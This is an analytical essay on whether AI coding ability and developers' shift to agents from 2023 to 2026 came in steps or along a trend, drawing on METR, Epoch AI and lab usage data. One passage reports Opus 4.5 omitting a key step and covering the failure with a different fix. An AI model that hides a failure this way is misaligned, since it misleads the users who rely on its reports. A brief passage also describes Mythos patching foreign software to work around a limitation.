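Developers also can't reliably detect a ten-point improvement from their own experience. After 20 similar tasks, a developer's estimate of the success rate has a standard error of about ten points, as large as the gap between the first two models in the example. Narrowing it to five points would take more than 80 tasks. Most people will therefore rely partly on what others say, and a few prominent accounts reach thousands of developers in the same week. This could make developers switch closer together in time than they would because of reliability alone. Interconnects expected social pressure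 to play a part, with developers who had switched telling doubters that their trouble was a "skill issue".

If imitation was important, developers should have switched to agents soon after their colleagues did, regardless of when new models were released, and some should have switched while still using an older model. Researchers could check this with company logs that record both individual developers and their teams.

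### The coding overhang

The last explanation is that the models could already do much more than people asked of them. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post from December 2025, starts from Karpathy's remark that he "could be 10X more powerful" if he properly combined the tools of the past year. The post argues that even leading programmers were still learning to use abilities the models already had. It also quotes Cherny, who said that some new colleagues used Claude best because they had no memories of older models' limits.

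A developer who replied to the post disagreed, reporting that Opus 4.5 could not design a way to restore a user's session after a lost connection. When the developer supplied the solution, the model wrote a correct plan but left out the essential step when implementing it, then covered the failure with a different fix. Another commenter agreed that there was an overhang but said much of it was in organisations, whose standard procedures predate agents.

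People use the same product in very different ways, which is consistent with some of them not using all that the models can do. Cursor reports that its most active 10% of users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. Among the top 1%, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top 10%. But heavy users may have work that suits agents better.

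Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives less support to the idea that skill brings a tenfold gain. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, and users from intermediate to expert did so 28% to 33% of the time, so most of the benefit came from basic competence. However, the study rated knowledge of the task, not skill with agents.

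Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most direct evidence of an overhang. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If the models' ability had set the limit, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch. Anthropic concluded that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

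Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving every action to watching for problems.

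Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A better model may finish the same job sooner, which would hide a jump in ability. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which would make a sudden jump look gradual. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the trend applies only to a tiny share of use. The longest turns also became shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to their jobs.

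The smooth rise is evidence against the idea that Opus 4.5 suddenly made much longer work possible. It is consistent with a threshold, because the threshold account starts from steady improvement and concerns how many tasks people delegate, not how long each one runs. A pure overhang is harder to defend, because it implies that Sonnet 4.5 would have served just as well once developers had learned to use it, and the developer who had both models convert tests found Sonnet 4.5 clearly worse. But if unused ability was even part of the cause, practice can change months after a release or between releases, so launch dates alone are a poor guide to when the next change will come.

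## February to December 2026: a year to test the pattern

From 2023 to 2025, models improved fairly steadily, and programmers changed how they worked at times that did not stand out in test scores. The year 2026 is the first chance to see whether that pattern continues. The shift to agents that began in December 2025 complicates the test because it was still spreading through the profession until about June, so growth in the number of programmers using agents that spring is part of the earlier change. Another step change would require a new default way of working, such as running many agents at once, leaving them to work overnight or accepting code without reading it all.

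### February: a larger gain, with less effect

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. On Epoch AI's ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, which had come out ten weeks earlier and scored 3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from about 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Claude therefore improved more in February than in November.

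Three weeks after the February models were released, Karpathy still dated the change to "specifically this last December", in the post that Willison reproduced. If developers responded to the size of an improvement, they should have dated the change to February, and Truell, at Cursor, did give the February models much of the credit. The threshold account explains Karpathy's date, because a developer who already delegates most work doesn't need to change anything to benefit when agents succeed more often.

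Opus 4.6 did come with one new way to work, "agent teams," in which several agents work on parts of a job at the same time. Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche* lists it among the model's features, along with a context window of a million tokens. Some heavy users of Cursor were already running agents in parallel. But most of the agent users in Stack Overflow's survey that spring ran one at a time, so the feature was available months before most developers had any use for it.

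### April to June: Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at finding security flaws. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from that spring, quotes Anthropic's report that early testers could for the first time "set and forget" tasks that took many hours. They described the task and how to check progress, then came back later. One tester found that the model had got its tools working on an unsupported system by downloading a program built for a different system and patching it.

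These were selected testers, and Anthropic chose which of their comments to publish. Its own staff were more cautious about how far the model could replace people. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that only one of 18 researchers surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months' work on its harness.

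The clearest early change was in computer security. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks with outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and patching flaws fast enough became the hard part. In May, a reader commenting on Willison's summary of the previous six months saw "a big inflection point" that spring for security researchers. Another wrote that the latest Codex models still struggled to vibe code a game.

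Most programmers first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, and could hand parts of a job to subagents working in parallel, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. Anthropic later temporarily suspended access, which gave developers a reason not to depend on the model.

Karpathy called Fable 5 a "step change forward, especially on long difficult tasks", according to CodingFleet, a company that sells access to the model. CodingFleet also reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day, which Stripe would have expected to take a team more than two months. Even if the saving was that large, other work may benefit less. Migrations suit agents unusually well because the old code defines what the new code must do.

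The ECI record again rose at a different time from the praise. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, raised the record by 3.2 points, the largest increase of the year up to August, while Fable 5 raised it by only 0.8. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, the gain was larger for people who already used Claude, because Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

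### Whether Mythos was a jump or a faster trend

The announcement of Mythos Preview started an argument about whether AI progress had sped up. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, and its earlier models had risen along a nearly straight line. Mythos Preview was well above that line. Anthropic then fitted lines with a bend in them and compared the slopes, in index points per year:

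| Model at which the line bends | Slope before | Slope after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The estimate of over eight months of progress in two comes from the second row. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by two months, and two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also gives the two models' scores, read off Anthropic's chart, as about 153 and 161. At the old rate, that 8-point gain takes only about six months, and a slope of 67.4 would have required a gain of 11 points in the two months. Todd also arrived at six months. Six months is therefore the safer estimate, and it still means progress was three times as fast as usual.

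The wide range in the table shows how much depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, which alone determines the later slope when the bend is at Opus 4.6. Todd considered four explanations for its score. It could have been a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Models could also have begun to learn general skills that make long tasks much easier, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. If either of the last two is right, the faster pace is likely to continue.

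Todd found the first two more plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it was much larger. Anthropic also said that the advances it could identify were made by human researchers working without significant help from AI, although it kept the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise concludes that the model was probably an outlier.

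Part of the disagreement was about which models to compare Mythos Preview with. Some people argued that it was on trend because its estimated score on Epoch AI's scale, the ECI, was unremarkable. A reader pointed out to Todd that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures and was not an independent measurement. Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models and roughly where one would expect the best model from any company to be. Anthropic had been somewhat behind OpenAI on the ECI, so it could have caught up without the whole field moving faster.

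The next releases supported the view that Mythos was a single jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, returned to the earlier trend, though it was probably a smaller class of model. The record score on the public ECI rose by 0.8 points between GPT-5.5 Pro in late April and the start of August. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, it would have risen by almost 4 points in that time, and at 28.8 points a year, by 8.

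The argument reopened in the autumn, when Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's progress had already crossed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

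### September to November: GPT-6 and Fable 5.2

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at the same price per token as Fable 5 (Willison, 2026). OODA Loop's *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* describes many enthusiastic posts from developers in the first few days. One developer who worked with financial data wrote that it "devastates Fable". These first impressions show that people liked the model, but they came too early to show a lasting change in how anyone worked.

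The model was also noticeably better at some kinds of software. Willison found that it paid more attention to detail and excelled at building 3D models, including gardens, shipyards and cityscapes. That matters for games, which agents had been struggling with in May. Automatic tests can check whether a game runs, but not whether it looks right or is fun, so training on them improves models less at making games than at most other coding. If agents became useful to game developers that autumn, those developers gained a way of working that web developers already had. But game developers are too small a share of the profession for this to meet the strict test.

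In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Fable 5.2 stood out on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the new model and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for the other models in the comparison.

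Nearly doubling the score in one release looks like a capability jump, at least on this measure. But Fable 5.2 ran at a high-effort setting, so some of the gain may have come from using more computation on each project. The index also covers freelance work in general, and freelancers usually deliver a finished piece, while most professional programmers maintain code for years. If developers again took four to six weeks to give a better model more complex work, any effect of Fable 5.2 on how they work would only have begun to appear in December.

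### How OpenAI's researchers used agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is the most detailed record of how habits changed that year. It reports that the median researcher at the company made only modest use of coding agents in January but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. OpenAI also compared the total time its agents ran with human working time. Agents ran for less time than people worked before June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday.

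OpenAI published a second report in November. By October, agents were running for about 46 hours a day per researcher, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Reaching 46 hours would take nearly six agents running throughout an eight-hour day, or nearly two running day and night. It's unclear from these figures which was more common, but researchers were clearly no longer watching each agent as it worked.

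Running agents for longer does not necessarily produce more. The investor Tunguz compared the August figure to paying for a second and third shift, and noted that engineers must then sort out whatever went wrong overnight. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. Still, they valued the agents highly; in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

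OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. The last two columns of this table apply the rule that delegating saves time when the success rate exceeds c/T. They give the longest a researcher could spend on briefing and review and still break even, for a three-hour task in the first row and a six-hour task in the second.

| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October | Break-even in March | Break-even in October |
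|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 min | 83 min |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 min | 126 min |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore still be worth using on long tasks. In March, using an agent on a three-hour task was worthwhile only if the researcher could brief it and check its work within about 40 minutes. By October, the researcher could spend twice as long. This helps explain why researchers began handing over so much more work that summer, even though agents remained unreliable.

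Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and writing it is closer to difficult professional programming than monitoring is.

These differences also make the overall improvement harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, and its September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown most since January. Better models probably account for much of the rise from 23% to 46%, but not necessarily all of it.

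The success rates are far below what benchmarks suggest. Fitting METR's formula to the two October figures, with typical task lengths of three and six hours, gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. That is about what GPT-5 achieved on METR's own tasks more than a year earlier. The same calculation for March gives a little under one hour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It extends METR's trend with ECI scores and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

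Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap if researchers gave agents some tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers also choose what to delegate based on what they think an agent can do, so they assign harder tasks as agents improve, which holds the success rate down.

OpenAI also reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Researchers could leave an agent alone for part of a long job, but usually not for all of it.

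Data from other companies suggest a similar trend. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the measure, which counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In the public repository for Codex, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor's work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate those times.

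### Eight times as much code

The year's most widely discussed figure came from Anthropic, which reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Anthropic warned that eightfold was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on lines of code, whatever their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

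Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa used a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If a is one half and AI doesn't help with their other work, multiplying the amount of code by 8 multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before AI, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

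AI often takes more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. They also write programs that they would never have bothered with by hand, such as small tools they use once. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with Kwa, thought these two effects together could bring the real increase down to about 2.5 times. With a still at one half, the formula gives:

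| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is as valuable as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI takes 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is of little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. The last row matches Greenblatt's 1.6, though Greenblatt did not use this method. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which row is most accurate without samples of the code. Even the lowest estimate is much larger than the 6% speed-up that TFD found in METR's trial of open-source developers. However, the people and tools were very different, and Anthropic's staff had unusually good access to new models.

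The timing of the increase is better evidence about step changes than its size. According to Kwa, Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code as before in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. The sharpest rise therefore came at the turn of the year, when other developers were also having AI write their code. But Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it, so their data can't be used to separate the effects of the two generations of model.

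The rate of commits to GitHub also rose about 14-fold. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. Agents can make many small commits, so this does not mean that developers produced 14 times as much software.

Anthropic reports that, with so much new code, human review became a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before an engineer can merge it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website, which makes it a poor substitute for a careful colleague. Many staff thought that Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026. Engineers therefore had reasons to read less of the code, but this evidence doesn't show how many no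 longer read all of it.

### The year under the two tests

No release from February to December 2026 clearly passes the strict test. The spread of agents up to June completed the change that began in December 2025, so crediting it to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 as a new change would count the same change twice. Running many agents at once was still not the default when Stack Overflow ran its spring survey.

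The evidence for a change in the autumn is much weaker. JetBrains finished its survey in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the survey could not have recorded a change that began in September. Willison (2026) wrote that agentic engineering "really took off" in 2026 at OpenAI, as it had for nearly everyone, but most of that growth was also part of the earlier change. A strict step change in late 2026 is possible, and surveys in spring 2027 would be the first good chance to detect it.

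Price is one reason to doubt that OpenAI's practice had already spread so far. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A developer who costs $100 an hour costs $800 for an eight-hour day, so matching that use would have cost an ordinary employer as much as three more developers for each one it already had. Few companies could have paid for that much use by everyone within a few months, though cheaper models may change this.

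The broad test gives a different result. In December 2025, developers such as Karpathy had agents write nearly all their code but stayed closely involved in each task. By the autumn of 2026, most of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and some of Mythos Preview's testers let it work unattended for hours. Managing several agents differs enough from working with one to count as a new way of working.

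It is debatable whether the practice was reliable enough. Agents completed only 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and someone who expects to trust a tool would not call that reliable. But the test is whether skilled users can rely on the whole way of working, including their own checking. OpenAI's researchers kept increasing their use for months, and the break-even times suggest they had good reason to. The practice therefore passes, though less clearly than the first agents did in 2025, and a cautious forecaster would count it as half an event.

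The best date for the change is between June and August 2026, when agents at OpenAI went from running for less time than people worked to running for three times as long. Most of that rise came before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, though researchers may have had early access to it. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in July, so no single model explains the rise.

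## Whether measured capability rises in steps or along a trend

The changes in programming practice since 2023 did not coincide with the largest improvements in test scores. This leaves open whether the scores themselves have risen in steps or steadily. If ability rises in occasional large steps, a forecaster can watch for the next one. Single releases matter less if ability rises steadily, and a forecast then depends on how fast it is rising and whether the rise is accelerating.

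### Every record since GPT-4

Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were rare at first. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 releases set records, with a median gap of 52 days. The table uses Epoch AI's scores through mid-August 2026 and puts each change in software engineering practice beside the last record before it.

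| Record-setting release | Date | Days since last record | Gain in points | Change in practice before the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 352 | 0.3 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | Apr 2024 | 40 | 1.1 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34 | 1.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 38 | 1.2 | AI editors (from mid-2024) |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 84 | 6.6 | |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 96 | 6.0 | |
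| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 104 | 2.0 | |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 16 | 2.4 | First working agents (May 2025) |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 55 | 0.5 | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 58 | 2.5 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 61 | 0.3 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 42 | 2.8 | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 23 | 2.0 | Agents write most code (December 2025) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 56 | 1.2 | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 28 | 2.3 | |
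| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 | 3.2 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 47 | 0.8 | Many agents at once (June to August 2026) |

When records come often, each gain is small. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the score rises 2 points in 52 days, and the 11 gains after o1 averaged 1.8 points. A long wait also makes the next gain larger, so a better test for a jump is how far a model's score is from the trend line on its release date. None of the 13 models was more than 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress, from Epoch AI's line. But Epoch AI fitted the line to these same 13 scores, so they were bound to lie fairly close to it.

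Comparing a release with the older trend is a fairer test of whether it was a capability jump. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning predicts a record of 134.3 in mid-December 2024, with a 90% range extending to about 139. o1 scored 142.7, which the line doesn't reach until more than a year later. In September, o1-mini had scored 4 points above the line but was still within the range. o1 was therefore the first release to depart clearly from the old trend, and no later record has clearly departed from the new one.

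The size of a step also depends on which models are included. Five of the 13 records belong to OpenAI's Pro models, slower and more expensive versions of its main ones. Excluding them raises Fable 5's gain from 0.8 points to 3.8, the largest since o1. A programmer who never used the Pro models had some reason to see Fable 5 as a step forward, as Karpathy did.

The record is also smoother than any one company's progress, because companies release models at different times. Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by 1.0 to 5.0 points at each of the next eight improvements. Someone who always switched to the best model would have seen more gradual improvement than someone who used only Claude, which improved in uneven steps.

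None of the four changes in practice came straight after one of the three largest gains. Each followed some record within a few months, but that is little evidence of a link, because a date picked at random between September 2024 and June 2026 falls on average about a month after the latest record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are missing from the table because neither set a record. Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend line on its release date, or about 16 weeks behind.

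### One jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) formally tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. It compared eight curves for each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allows both a sudden jump and a change of slope.

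A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted new scores. It fitted each curve to the early releases only, used it to predict later scores, and recorded the error. It then added one more release and repeated this until it had used all the data. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each fit. For the ECI, for example, the first fit used data up to June 2024, so a curve did well only if it accurately predicted reasoning models' scores once a few of them had been released.

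The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models first jumped above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that steepen gradually did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers already knew which models were reasoning models, while the break in one of the rival curves had to be estimated from the data.

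A steeper slope accounts for about three quarters of the progress above the old trend, and an initial jump accounts for the rest. In Epoch AI's later figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the old trend line in September 2024. By June 2026, it is about 18 points above where the old line would have been.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on these conditions, so progress there may not have sped up. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the faster trend applies mainly to work that companies train for, such as programming inside a harness, and programmers should have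 felt the acceleration more than most people.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. The April date may be early because the analysis fitted a line that can bend but not jump, and such a line has to start bending before a jump to reach the scores that follow it. The burst of records in spring 2024, when other companies caught up with GPT-4, may also have made the estimated date earlier.

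### METR's doubling times

On METR's measure, steady progress means that the time horizon takes the same time to double at every level. METR's estimates of this doubling time have mostly become shorter:

| Published | Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original tasks, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
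| January 2026 | Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR's original report raised the possibility that growth had sped up, with horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

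Greenblatt also noted that 2025 had brought no very large jumps, although one had seemed plausible. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and several had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt had thought these efforts might produce an eight-hour horizon by the summer, but GPT-5's was between two and four hours, depending on the set of tasks. Large increases in spending therefore seem to have kept the trend going, or made it somewhat steeper, without producing a visible step.

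Part of the change in METR's figures came from revising the tasks. For models since 2023, the original tasks give a doubling time of 165 days and the revised ones 131 days, so the estimate fell by a fifth without any model getting better. The revision lowered the time horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The first GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, which raised the number of doublings between them from 5.7 to 6.5. METR considers the new set better, but says it probably measures a slightly different trend. The 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days.

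*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report for the last quarter of the year, gives the November doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between METR's two January estimates, so on its own it doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026, though it does count against a slowdown.

METR also tested models on work that computers can't score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programming involves judgement too, and the doubling time is a poor guide to how well models handle that part of the work.

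### Whether progress sped up again

METR's other report that November, its assessment of Anthropic, concerns a possible second acceleration. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

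Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making their scores a poorer guide to real progress.

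In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this and have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case, because Anthropic redacted evidence. The company said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

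The report also provides evidence on whether Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. If it was a single jump, later models' scores should follow a line above the old one and parallel to it. If the trend became faster, the gap between their scores and the old line should keep growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

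Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of how much such estimates depend on the dates chosen. The next table shows how fast the best score grew, in points per year, over three periods. The first runs from Claude 3 Opus to the best model available in early October 2025. The other two start from that model and end on different days.

| Best score | Up to early October 2025 | From then to 9 June 2026 | From then to 13 August 2026 |
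|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7 times) | 17.8 (1.4 times) |
| Any company | 14.8 | 18.2 (1.2 times) | 14.4 (no change) |

Ending the count on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, makes recent progress look faster, while ending it in mid-August, after 65 days without a new record, makes it look slower. Anthropic's acceleration shows up with either end date, but the acceleration for the field as a whole disappears if the count runs to August. METR's figure may be more accurate because its data continued into October and included unreleased models. Some of Anthropic's faster growth may also have come from catching up with OpenAI.

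### How noise can look like a jump

The clearest apparent jump on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, compared with about 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, which was released 73 days earlier. The 131-day doubling time that METR had published the week before implies a rise to about 7 hours over that period. METR then recalculated the horizon without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, and Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed about the same, as most models' did, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was on trend once the public tasks were removed.

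A few machine-learning problems accounted for most of the difference. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the improvement was real. Opus 4.6 was probably just very good at this kind of optimisation work. But a real improvement on a few tasks looks the same on the chart as a broad improvement in ability.

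METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 8 and 20 hours is nearly six months of progress. The full interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) covers about 16 months.

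The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set, none of which took people more than about 30 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the trend would pass METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates in less than two months. The chart therefore mostly stopped being useful for distinguishing a jump from a trend shortly before Mythos Preview, when people most wanted to use it that way.

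Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR prefers to time several people on each task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

Some errors also bias the results in one direction. In early 2026 METR found a mistake in its software that had made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Errors in task lengths also matter. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be listed among the longest. Only the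 best models can do those tasks, so the error raises those models' horizons most. METR's attempt to correct for it lowered their 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Errors like these bend the end of the chart upwards, just as a real acceleration would. The 80% horizon cannot settle which it is, because METR calculates it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon and says the two are not fully independent estimates. A model that improves only on very hard tasks can therefore appear to get worse on easy ones.

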